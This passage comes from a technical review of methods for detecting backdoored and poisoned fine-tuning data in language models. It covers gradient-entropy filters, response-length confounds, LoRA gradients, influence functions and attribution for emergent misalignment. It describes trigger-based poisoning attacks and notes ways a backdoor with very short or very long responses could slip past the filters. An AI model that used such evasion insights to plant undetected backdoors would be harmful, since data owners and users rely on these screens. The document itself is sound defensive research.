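| Average | 97.17% | 79.37% | 73.38% |

GraCeFul has near-perfect precision on poisoned data, but it cannot identify a clean dataset. It always splits the examples into two groups and deletes one, so on WebQA it deleted nearly half of the good examples.

GradSentry did much better on average, but its results varied widely between datasets. It flagged 0.06% of the clean examples in FreebaseQA and 10.6% in WebQA. The WebQA figure is about 362 examples, slightly more than the number of poisoned examples in the other experiment, so a large number of flags is weak evidence of an attack.

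This difference would matter a lot in a larger dataset. Suppose 100,000 examples include 50 poisoned ones and GradSentry catches them all. A person would have to read about 110 flagged examples to find the 50 at FreebaseQA's false positive rate, but about 10,700 at WebQA's.

### Response length as another explanation

Zhao and colleagues' explanation of why poisoned examples have high scores may be wrong. GradSentry computes the gradients before the model has trained on the data, so the model hasn't yet learned what the trigger does. At that stage, "cf" or a biblical phrase is just another part of the prompt, and the malicious text in the response is unexpected with or without it. Adding that text to a clean example, without a trigger, would probably raise its score by about as much.

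In every attack, both groups created the malicious response by keeping the correct answer and appending a fixed sentence that invited the reader to click a link for more information. Wu and colleagues give average response lengths of only 4.8 to 5.6 tokens for the four datasets. The appended sentence adds roughly a dozen more, so a typical poisoned response is about three times as long as a clean one.

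Length directly limits the score. Zhao and colleagues write the output-layer gradient for one example as

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens that count towards the loss. At each position t, pₜ lists the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else, and hₜ is the last hidden state. Each term is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix with a single non-zero singular value. The sum of T such matrices has at most T non-zero singular values, so its rank is at most T. Keeping only a corner of the gradient matrix can't increase the rank.

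As *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes, the exponential of this kind of entropy, called the effective rank, can't exceed the matrix's actual rank. It reaches the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. After dividing by ln 16, the highest possible GradSentry score for T tokens is therefore ln T / ln 16, up to a maximum of 1:

| Tokens in the loss | Highest possible score |
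|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

The thresholds that best separated clean from poisoned examples were about 0.75 on FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ. If only response tokens count, a five-token answer can't reach that threshold, whatever its content, while a poisoned response of 17 tokens can reach any score up to 1. GradSentry may therefore be partly measuring response length.

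This explanation is an inference from the formula and the average lengths, but it fits two other results. First, changing the trigger changed F1 by less than four percentage points on any one dataset, as expected if the score depended mainly on the malicious response, which was the same in every attack. Second, response length could explain the overlap on WebQA. The training prompt for that dataset calls for all the relevant answers, separated by semicolons, so some clean responses are lists. Longer clean responses could have higher scores, and the best threshold for WebQA was higher, at 0.81 to 0.82. A response must have at least ten tokens to reach 0.82.

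However, the table gives only upper limits. A long response can still have a low score if its tokens push the weights in similar directions. Length could therefore explain why clean answers have low scores without fully explaining why the poisoned ones score so high.

The explanation also depends on whether prompt tokens count towards the loss. Many training programs leave them out, but neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues say whether they did. Average input lengths range from 73 to 467 tokens, so if prompt tokens counted, every example would have far more than 16 tokens and the limit would never apply. The CoQA results give some reason to think prompt tokens were left out. GradSentry separated the two groups almost perfectly there, even though a dozen extra tokens would add under 3% to the average input of 467. A screener should check the training code, which should show which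 tokens count, before relying on the scores.

GraCeFul doesn't measure the spread of a gradient, so this limit doesn't apply to it in the same way. But the fixed sentence could also explain its results. Every poisoned gradient contains similar terms from the same dozen tokens, so the poisoned examples should form one cluster. If 10% of a company's support replies ended with a standard disclaimer, they could form a similar cluster, and GraCeFul might delete them.

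Neither group compared its filter with a search for repeated phrases. The malicious sentence appears 500 times in a training set of 5,000 answers, so such a search would find it easily without a model. Tests on these attacks therefore don't show that gradients can reveal poison that filtering by content would miss.

### High entropy in good data

A wide spread of gradient directions can also be a sign of useful data. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li et al., 2025) measured the effective rank of gradients for good and bad training examples. It used gradients from the attention layers instead of the output layer and computed the loss only on response tokens.

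They first sorted WizardLM, an instruction dataset, by four existing measures of quality, and compared the 200 best examples on each measure with the 200 worst. On all four, the best examples had a much higher effective rank. When a reward model judged the responses, for example, the average effective rank in one set of attention matrices was 131 for the best examples and 39 for the worst. In the same matrices, it was 361 for difficult maths problems with long reasoning traces and 203 for easier problems with reasoning traces.

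Length may account for some of this pattern too, because reasoning traces are usually much longer than ordinary answers. Whatever the reason, a filter that removes examples with high spectral entropy could remove some of the best data. It is hard to tell from the four question-answering datasets, which have short answers, how often this would happen in a mixture of chat, code and mathematics.

The size of the gradient might help distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues found that better examples usually had smaller gradients and a higher effective rank, presumably because the model already gave their responses fairly high probability. An unexpected link at the end of an answer should produce a larger gradient. GradSentry discards the gradient's size when it converts the singular values into shares of their total, so a screener could try keeping that total as a second score.

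### A length-matched test

A simple first step is to rank the examples by response length in tokens and calculate the AUC, which requires no gradients. If length alone separates poisoned from clean examples almost as well as GradSentry does, the published results give little reason to use the more complicated score.

A stronger test would make the clean and poisoned responses equally long by appending a harmless sentence of about a dozen tokens to each clean answer and leaving the poisoned answers unchanged. The added sentences would need to vary so that they don't form a pattern of their own. If GradSentry's AUC then fell to around 0.5, length would explain the original separation, whereas an AUC still near 1 would mean that the score detects something else about the malicious text.

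The same experiment should include examples with the malicious sentence but no trigger. If they score as high as the triggered ones, the filter is responding to the appended text and not to the link between trigger and response. It would still help find that text, but there would be less reason to expect it to find other kinds of backdoor.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler check of this kind on a different filter, which compares training gradients with those of known unsafe responses. They tested whether the filter mainly removed short responses. The removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main parts of the dataset, so response length did not seem to explain which examples the filter removed.

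Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to evade it. Recall stayed at 100%, but the attacker used the same malicious text as before, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who choose a different response.

### Backdoors with other kinds of response

A very short malicious response would be a useful test. In Wan and colleagues' attack, the model learns to call any text about James Bond positive. If "positive" is one token and the loss covers only the response, the gradient has one non-zero singular value and GradSentry's score is 0. Even with an end-of-response token, the score can't exceed 0.25. GradSentry removes only examples with high scores, so it would keep all of these poisoned examples. GraCeFul might also work poorly, because clean examples labelled "positive" would have similar gradients.

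Long responses can also make poisoned examples hard to separate from clean ones. If the command in Pallakonda and colleagues' credential-stealing attack takes up 20 of 400 response tokens, it contributes only 20 of the 400 terms in the gradient. Clean responses of that length can also have scores up to 1, so there may be no gap between clean and poisoned scores in which to set a threshold.

Reddy and colleagues point out that both filters target backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. They contrast these backdoors with training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The insecure-code examples have no trigger, and each contains different code, so a gradient filter has no repeated response to detect.

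## How low-rank adapters change the signals

Gradient filters such as GradSentry use the gradient of a full weight matrix. Someone training a LoRA adapter might prefer the adapter's own gradients, which are far smaller and are computed during training anyway. Before training starts, however, the gradient of the adapter's A matrix is zero, and the gradient of its B matrix holds only a small random sample of the information in the full gradient. Adapters also affect how the loss on each example changes during training, so a screening run with an adapter may not show what full fine-tuning would learn.

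### The gradients of A and B

Let G be the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the full matrix W. A small change dW changes the loss by tr(Gᵀ dW), the sum of the products of matching entries. With an adapter, W can change only through B and A:

dW = (α/r)(dB · A + B · dA)

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, substitute this into the change in loss and collect the terms that multiply dB and dA. These terms are the two gradients:

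gradient for B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

Since B usually starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero at the first step for every example. The gradient for B is G multiplied by the r random rows of A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 4, this multiplication reduces 16.8 million numbers to 16,384.

Training with a low-rank adapter can lose information contained in the full gradient. Suppose W is a 2 by 2 matrix, the rank and α are both 1, and A is (0.5, 0.5). One example has a full gradient of 1 for the top left weight and 0 for the others, while a second has 1 for the top right weight and 0 for the others. These full gradients are orthogonal, but both examples give B the gradient (0.5, 0). A third example, whose gradients for those two weights are equal and opposite and 0 for the others, gives B a gradient of zero.

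Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared size of B's gradient, averaged over the random choice of A, is proportional to the squared size of G. A single draw of A can give a value far from this average. If an example's gradient lies along one input direction, the squared size of B's gradient typically varies by about √(2/r) of its mean, which is 71% at rank 4 and 18% at rank 64.

The same random directions limit what the model can learn at first. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) shows that if A stays fixed, each step of gradient descent changes W in proportion to G AᵀA instead of G. B's gradient is therefore a fair guide to the adapter's first step but a poor one to how the example would change the model in full fine-tuning.

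A's gradient is hard to interpret even after that step. With plain gradient descent, B becomes −η(α/r) Ḡ Aᵀ, where Ḡ is the average gradient of the first batch. The gradient that example i then gives A is

−η(α/r)² A Ḡᵀ Gᵢ

The gradient for A is zero if Gᵢ pushes the layer's output in directions unrelated to the first batch. A poisoned example unlike anything in that batch could therefore have an unusually small gradient for A, and a filter that flags large gradients might miss it. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) warns that both gradients can stay small and uninformative for many steps.

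These problems are worst at the start of training. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* that A's gradient need not be zero in an adapter that has already been trained, or with PiSSA, which initializes both matrices from the main singular directions of the original weights. DataInf, an influence function designed for adapters, avoids the zero gradient by using gradients from a trained adapter.

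### GradSentry on different layers

GradSentry's score couldn't distinguish between examples using A's initial gradient, which is all zeros. To avoid dividing by zero, the method replaces any singular value below 10⁻¹² with 10⁻¹², so all 16 singular values would be equal and every example would get the maximum score of 1. B's gradient has at most r non-zero singular values. If the formula still divides by ln 16, B's score at rank 4 can't exceed ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5, which is below GradSentry's fallback threshold of 0.7.

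Zhao and colleagues compared 28 matrices in Llama-2-7B, including six B matrices from a rank-4 adapter, when 10% of the examples were poisoned. The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the F1 at the best possible threshold, which a real screener couldn't find without knowing which examples were poisoned.

| Gradient used | Recall | F1, automatic threshold | F1, best possible threshold |
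|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 100% | 99.80% | 99.90% |
| Last layer, query matrix | 98.80% | 98.90% | 98.90% |
| Last layer, query adapter B | 99.40% | 27.31% | 39.10% |
| Last layer, key matrix | 99.40% | 19.42% | 83.65% |
| Middle layer, query matrix | 100% | 19.42% | 60.43% |
| Middle layer, query adapter B | 99.60% | 25.01% | 66.61% |
| Middle layer, feed-forward output matrix | 100% | 18.18% | 95.37% |

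Zhao and colleagues chose the middle-layer query adapter as the best adapter module because its F1 was highest at the best possible threshold. With the automatic threshold, it flagged roughly 70% of the dataset. Its recall was 99.60%, but its F1 of 25.01% implies a precision of about 14%.

An F1 of 18.18% is what a filter gets by flagging every example. Recall is then 100% and precision is 10%, the share of the data that is poisoned:

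F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.1818

The feed-forward matrix in the middle layer had exactly this F1 score, although its scores separated most of the poison from the clean data. The automatic rule put the threshold in the wrong place, and a better threshold would have raised the F1 to 95.37%.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the output layer's success to its position, since a backdoor changes the model's output. Position alone doesn't explain why the query and key matrices in the last layer differ so much, but response length might. In the last layer, the query at one token affects only the prediction made at that token. If the loss counts only response tokens, only they contribute to the query gradient, so its rank can't exceed the number of response tokens. The key gradient doesn't have this limit, because keys also affect predictions at later tokens and so prompt tokens contribute too.

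The other matrices in the last layer mostly fit this explanation. Those limited by response length had F1 scores of 98.91% to 99.50%, while the value matrix, which the prompt also affects, had 92.35%. The adapter results also fit, because at rank 4 a five-token answer and a 17-token poisoned response both reach the adapter's limit of four non-zero singular values, so length no longer separates them. The middle-layer feed-forward matrix is harder to explain this way, because its scores separated the groups fairly well even though prompt tokens contribute to its gradient.

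### Contested examples during adapter training

Tracking losses avoids these problems with adapter gradients, but the type of training still matters. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied examples on which human annotators disagree. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each tracked example had labels from 100 annotators. Steele measured disagreement as the entropy of the shares of annotators who chose each answer, using GradSentry's formula without the division by ln 16. A split of 90, 5 and 5 gives an entropy of 0.39, and one of 60, 30 and 10 gives 0.90. Steele called examples below 0.4 clean and those at 0.7 or above contested.

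Steele trained six models, from the 66-million-parameter DistilBERT to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B. Each training set contained about 1,200 tracked examples and 20,000 ordinary ones. Steele logged the loss on every tracked example at 39 checkpoints over five epochs.

With LoRA, the average loss on contested examples rose in all six models. In BERT at rank 16, for example, it rose by 0.161 while the loss on clean examples fell by 0.285. Under full fine-tuning, which Steele ran only on the four smaller models, the loss fell on both groups.

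Contested examples also had a higher average loss over the whole run. The table shows how the correlation between average loss and entropy changed with rank, along with accuracy on held-out examples, where guessing would get about 33%. Each row comes from a single run per model.

| LoRA rank | RoBERTa correlation | RoBERTa accuracy | BERT correlation | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 44.6% | 0.113 | 33.3% |
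| 2 | 0.282 | 51.8% | 0.121 | 36.6% |
| 4 | 0.304 | 54.1% | 0.181 | 41.9% |
| 8 | 0.325 | 58.4% | 0.229 | 50.8% |
| 16 | 0.330 | 60.7% | 0.247 | 55.4% |
| 32 | 0.341 | 60.1% | 0.274 | 54.8% |

Full fine-tuning gave RoBERTa a correlation of 0.416 and an accuracy of 66.7%. The two Qwen models, fine-tuned with LoRA, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.42. Even the strongest correlation explains only about 18% of the variation in average loss, so a screener couldn't reliably pick out contested examples using loss alone.

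Steele attributes the rising loss to the low rank of the adapter, which may be unable to fit both groups at once. Wrong majority labels don't seem to be the cause, because training on the annotators' full distribution of answers produced almost the same rise.

The learning rate could explain why the adapters' loss on contested examples rose. Steele used the same rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for every configuration, although people often train adapters at higher rates than full models, so the adapters may have been at an earlier stage of learning. A model that starts with equal probabilities for the three answers has a loss of 1.10 on every example. As it learns the clear cases, it becomes more confident, which can raise its loss on contested ones until it memorises them. The low accuracy at small ranks fits this explanation, as does the result for Qwen2.5-3B, whose loss on contested examples rose more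 at rank 16 (0.131) than at rank 4 (0.098). If too small a rank were the whole cause, one would expect a larger rise at rank 4. Training the adapters at several learning rates would help show whether the learning rate is responsible.

These experiments tested ambiguity, and none of the examples came from an attacker. The test closest to poisoning replaced the labels of 30% or 60% of the clean examples with random ones. The average loss over the run rose only from 0.719 to 0.726 at 30% and 0.728 at 60%. Steele gives the effect size as d = 0.20 (the difference in means divided by a standard deviation). For two normal distributions that far apart, the AUC would be about 0.56. Many examples kept their original labels and some random labels would have been correct by chance, which makes the average effect smaller. Still, the result gives little support for using LoRA loss curves to find individual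 label errors.

Steele also compared the average gradients of clean and contested examples in RoBERTa. Under full fine-tuning, their cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) fell from about 0.95 to 0.25. With a rank-4 adapter, it stayed around 0.80, so a filter that looks for unusual gradient directions would have a weaker signal. Gradient size was more useful, since the median for contested examples was 3.9 times that for clean ones. The comparison covers one model and one run.

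### Backdoors and random label errors

Whether an adapter learns the poison also affects what a screener can detect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker flips labels at random to make the model worse.

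Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, the dot product of the gradients that two inputs give a model's output. They assume an infinitely wide network, for which this kernel stays constant during training. They also start by assuming that LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in only one layer, and later extend the proof to all layers. The difference between the two kernels at that layer is

K_LoRA − K_full = hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′

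where h and h′ are the layer's inputs for the two examples and I is the identity matrix. AᵀA has at most r non-zero eigenvalues, and with the usual starting values for A each is about 1/3 in a very wide layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and a rank-8 adapter, the other 4,088 are zero. LoRA therefore confines the gradients to a few directions and makes them smaller.

Liang and colleagues argue less formally about how this affects particular attacks. A backdoor works best when the gradients of triggered and clean examples are close to perpendicular, because the model can then learn the trigger without losing its normal behaviour. With fewer directions available, the gradients are less likely to be close to perpendicular. Flipped labels do most damage when their gradients lie along the same line as the clean ones, which is more likely when all gradients share a few directions. Steele measured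 high gradient similarity under LoRA, which is consistent with this argument, but the measurement came from ambiguous examples.

Liang and colleagues tested their predictions on BERT-large with six two-class text tasks. For the backdoor, they appended a short string of punctuation to some examples and changed their labels to 1. Under this attack, LoRA scored up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some datasets, including SST-2, and about the same on COLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Random label flips reduced LoRA's accuracy more than full fine-tuning's, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels grew, though it was small on SST-2.

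They also varied the rank from 4 to 512. Higher ranks held up better against flipped labels and worse against the backdoor. But they used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low ranks and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for high ranks and full fine-tuning, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of rank. They had predicted that the spread of A's starting values would affect resistance to label flips, but it made almost no difference. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because A changes during real training, while the theory holds the kernel constant.

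*Poison with Style* (2026) provides some independent support. In its attack on a code model, the share of vulnerable code rose as the adapter's rank went from 4 to 32.

A low rank is still a weak defence. Without a filter, the backdoors in Zhao and colleagues' rank-4 adapters succeeded more than 90% of the time in 14 of 16 tests. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that training an adapter on clean data often leaves a backdoor in the base model intact.

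### Which layers to log

A screener can compute the gradient for a frozen weight matrix even when training changes only the adapter. For attacks that append unexpected text, the evidence best supports using the output layer's gradient, provided the screener checks for the effect of response length.

Other purposes may call for other layers. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) selected useful training data for Llama-2-7B and got the best results from gradients around layer 15 of 32. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes an earlier finding that the first layers are best for estimating influence. It therefore makes sense to log one feed-forward matrix from the middle of the model and one from the last layer, as well as the output layer.

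Each of these matrices should have its own score and threshold, because combining all the gradients into one vector would give some layers far too much weight. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gradient energy (the average squared size of the gradient) that adapters on 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B would receive. A single feed-forward matrix in layer 6 accounted for 14.7% to 18.2% of the total, whereas an equal share would be 0.4%. That matrix ranked first even before fine-tuning, so its large gradient is mainly a property of the base model.

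### Whether an adapter run predicts full fine-tuning

Training an adapter is a cheap way to screen data for a later full fine-tuning run. The best evidence that the results carry over comes from Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They trained five adapters on GPT-2 for two epochs and measured the size of each example's adapter gradient after each epoch. An example ranked highly if its gradient shrank a lot and the five adapters agreed on its final size:

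score = [(G₁ − G₂) / G₁] × (1 / V₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the average gradient sizes after the two epochs, and V₂ is the variance across the adapters after the second. (The full formula adds a small constant to each denominator.)

They then trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the top 5% to 15% of examples, using LoRA for half of the runs and full fine-tuning for the other half. In 19 of 24 comparisons, their selection matched or beat both random examples and an established filter. In a small human evaluation, a 13-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned on 10% of the Alpaca dataset won 44 comparisons, lost 37 and tied 19 against one trained on the whole dataset. A ranking from small adapters can therefore identify useful examples for full fine-tuning of a much larger model. Their experiments did not include poisoned data.

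Finding no poisoned examples in an adapter run is only weak evidence that the data is safe. If Liang and colleagues are right, a low-rank adapter may fail to learn a backdoor that full fine-tuning would learn, and the triggered examples would then lack the very low loss that often reveals them. Full fine-tuning also has more capacity to memorise label errors, so the same examples could rank differently by final loss in the two runs.

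The safest approach is to screen with the same training method, rank and learning rate as the final run. If that takes too much compute, the screener can train with both the screening setup and the final setup on a few thousand examples, including some with known label errors and a harmless planted trigger, and check whether both runs rank the label errors and trigger examples near the same end of the list.

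## Tracing a bad behaviour back to training examples

Sometimes a screener learns of a model's bad behaviour before finding the training examples that caused it. For example, a user might report that a fine-tuned model praises everything that mentions James Bond, or a test might show that it answers harmful questions it used to refuse. The screener can then look for the training examples that made those responses more likely. This is called training data attribution, and influence functions are its best-known method.

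### The influence function

Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples. Someone now gives one example, z, a small extra weight ε and minimises again. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive how far the weights move. At the old minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. At the new one they must cancel with ε times z's gradient included, which for a very small ε requires

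H · dθ/dε + g(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

If φ is a number that measures the bad behaviour, the chain rule gives the influence of z on it:

I(z, φ) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the per-example gradient of z, and ∇φ is the gradient of φ, the measure of the behaviour, which is often the loss on one bad response. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction, and its inverse converts a small change in the training gradient into the resulting shift in the weights.

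Using the inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking that a plain dot product gives. Suppose a model has two weights and H is diagonal, with entries 10 and 0.1. The bad response has gradient (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their dot products with the bad response's gradient are 1 and 0.5, so the first example ranks higher. With the inverse Hessian, the first example's influence is −0.1 and the second's is −5. The rest of the data constrain the first weight strongly and the second only weakly, so a small push on the second weight moves it a long way.

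If φ is the loss on a bad response, a negative influence means that extra weight on the example makes the response more likely. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the same formula gives θ̂ + H⁻¹g(z)/n as the estimated weights after deletion. A defender could use this estimate to try to undo the example's effect without retraining. This is a form of machine unlearning, and any error in the influence estimate carries over to the edited model.

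The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a neural network. The Hessian is also enormous, with about 4.3 billion entries even for one adapter with 65,536 weights.

### TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. One step of gradient descent on example z changes the weights by −η g(z). To a first approximation, the loss on a bad response z′ then falls by

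η g(z) · g(z′)

Adding up this quantity over every step that used z would give its total contribution. Nobody saves the weights at every step, so TracIn uses a few checkpoints to stand in for the rest:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · gₖ(z′)

ηₖ is the learning rate around checkpoint k, and gₖ is a gradient computed with that checkpoint's weights. Here is an example with two weights and two checkpoints:

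| | Learning rate | Gradient of bad response | Gradient of example A | Gradient of example B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.05 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |

A's score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.6, and B's is 0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.25. A positive score means that the example lowered the loss on the bad response, so the sign is the opposite of the influence function's. Someone with only the final checkpoint would conclude that B worked slightly against the bad response, even though B had helped to teach that response early in training.

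TracIn estimates influence and also reflects training dynamics, since it depends on how each example's gradient changed during the run. Many later methods keep only the gradient dot product at the last checkpoint. Apart from its sign, this is the influence function with the Hessian H replaced by the identity matrix.

### With and without a known behaviour

If z and z′ are the same example, the score becomes Σₖ ηₖ ‖gₖ(z)‖², known as self-influence. It is 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. Self-influence measures how much training on an example helps the model fit it, and can be computed without a known bad behaviour. Label errors usually score high because their gradients stay large. The model soon fits triggered examples, so their gradients shrink and self-influence can miss them, much as a filter for high loss does.

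A screener can find those examples by measuring each training example's influence on a chosen target, but someone has to supply the target. For the credential-stealing agent of Pallakonda and colleagues, the target would be a triggering prompt paired with a response containing the upload command. Without a target, the screener has to rely on self-influence or on the gradient filters that don't need one.

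### Cheaper approximations

EK-FAC, the usual approximation for large models, replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with a product of much smaller matrices. DataInf, published in 2023 for LoRA adapters, goes further. It approximates H as the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI over the training examples, where λ is a small constant that makes the matrices invertible. Inverting that average is expensive, so DataInf averages the inverses instead, because each has a simple formula:

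(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

With t as the gradient of the target, the influence becomes

I(z, φ) ≈ −(1/λ)[t · g(z) − (1/n) Σᵢ (t · gᵢ)(gᵢ · g(z)) / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

This formula needs only dot products between gradients. The first term compares gradients directly, and the second discounts directions that many training examples share. Swapping the order of averaging and inversion introduces an error. For example, the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose inverse is 0.4, while the average of their inverses is 0.625. DataInf shows that its bound on the error grows with the number of weights in a layer, so the method suits small adapters.

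They tested it on label errors by flipping 20% of the labels in several two-class text datasets and training RoBERTa adapters on them. They found the flipped labels more reliably by ranking examples by their influence on validation loss than by using plain dot products. The test targeted ordinary accuracy, so it needed correctly labelled validation data but not a particular misbehaviour to trace.

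LESS, from 2024, adapts TracIn to the Adam optimiser and compresses the adapter gradients with a random projection. It compares gradients by the angle between them, so that an example can't rank highly just because its gradient is large. It was designed to select useful training data for a target task, but a screener can give it unsafe examples as its target and remove the training data it selects.

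### Attribution against content classifiers

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that moderation classifiers take a lot of compute to train, recognise only fixed categories of harm, and contain no information about how the target model learns. Attribution can instead work from a few examples of the behaviour that worries the screener.

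Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *DATE-LM*. They took 66 to 97 unsafe examples from one of three collections and hid them among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They then trained an adapter on the mixture and ranked every example in it by its similarity to 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. In a harder version, they also added 66 to 121 refusals of harmful requests, which a good filter should keep.

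The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare examples better than AUC does. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores less than 0.01. The attribution methods used Llama-3.2-1B. The "Hidden states" method compares the model's internal representations without gradients.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 | not given |
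| Llama-Guard-3-8B (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 | not given |
| Hidden states | 0.759 | 0.597 | not given |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 2.5 |
| Gradient angle | 0.686 | 0.510 | 1.25 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 12 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 10 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 1.25 |

The best classifiers outscored the other methods, and adding the refusals hardly affected them. The gradient methods lost between a quarter and almost half of their score. On one collection, JailbreakBench, all five gradient methods ranked the unsafe examples perfectly without the refusals, but scored between 0.37 and 0.60 with them. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to style. A refusal and a compliant answer can respond to the same kind of prompt in similar language, and the gradients apparently reflect much of what the two share.

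DataInf's approximation of the Hessian was almost no better than the plain dot product and took eight times as long. Gradient comparisons took 8 to 9 GPU hours on the 8-billion-parameter model, which was too large for either DataInf or EK-FAC.

In the version without refusals, Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained. LESS produced a safer model than WildGuard in all nine combinations of model and collection, which seems to favour attribution despite its weaker detection scores. But the retraining results are noisy. On JailbreakBench, hidden states ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly for Llama-3.1-8B, yet removing the top 30 raised the attack success rate from 60% to 74%. Removing harmful examples should not make a model less safe, so differences of several points between the methods may be due to chance.

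The choice of target matters even more for someone investigating an incident, who may have only the model's own unsafe responses to start from. In most of these tests, the target was a prompt paired with an unsafe answer from the same collection as the hidden examples. When Jiao and colleagues instead used Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses as targets, LESS's score on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002, no better than chance.

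Most of an unsafe response is harmless, which adds noise to attribution. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* points out that a few critical tokens make a text unsafe, while many others are stop words or ordinary facts. A gradient or hidden state for the whole text mixes the critical tokens with the neutral ones. The paper's method reduces the contribution of the neutral tokens in both the targets and the training examples, which significantly improved detection of jailbreak examples and gender bias.

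### Retraining to check a ranking

Detection scores treat every bad example as equally bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, cars or education. They then asked it 44 unrelated or loosely related questions, ten times each, and had another model judge the answers.

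Models trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% ranked as least influential raised it to almost 55%. Each condition used 12 training runs with different random seeds, so these results are much less likely to be flukes than results from single runs.

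Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranked dataset into tenths and trained a separate model on each. Higher-ranked tenths generally produced more misalignment, even in the middle of the ranking. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth. A model trained only on low-ranked examples still became misaligned.

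WildGuard classified all the examples as harmful, and removing those it scored as worst had no significant effect. In a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, it separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Filtering with WildGuard still changed the misalignment rate no more than filtering with EK-FAC did. An accurate classifier is therefore enough to remove bad advice from a mixture, but attribution helps when all the data are bad and the aim is to find the most damaging examples.

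It is unclear what makes an example influential. Loss and length predicted influence poorly. Examples with overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to rank higher in influence, but selecting examples for those qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence directly.

These results used the model's own answers as targets, an approach that had failed for Jiao and colleagues. The difference may be due to how Paulo and colleagues combined the answers. They scored ten answers to each question for alignment, subtracted the average from each score, and used the result to weight that answer's gradient. Answers above and below the average therefore had weights of opposite sign, which cancels much of what the answers have in common, such as being written in English or giving advice.

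### Concepts as targets

Kowal and colleagues address the same problem by changing what the gradient measures. A search based on a single response depends on that response's particular words. In one of their examples, a model explained how to take violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. An ordinary influence function linked the response to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

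Their method, Concept Influence, starts with a vector v that represents a trait, such as "evil", in one of the model's layers. It keeps the influence formula but replaces the gradient of the loss on the response with the gradient of v · a, where a is the layer's activation on that response. For the revenge response, the highest-ranked themes were now historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

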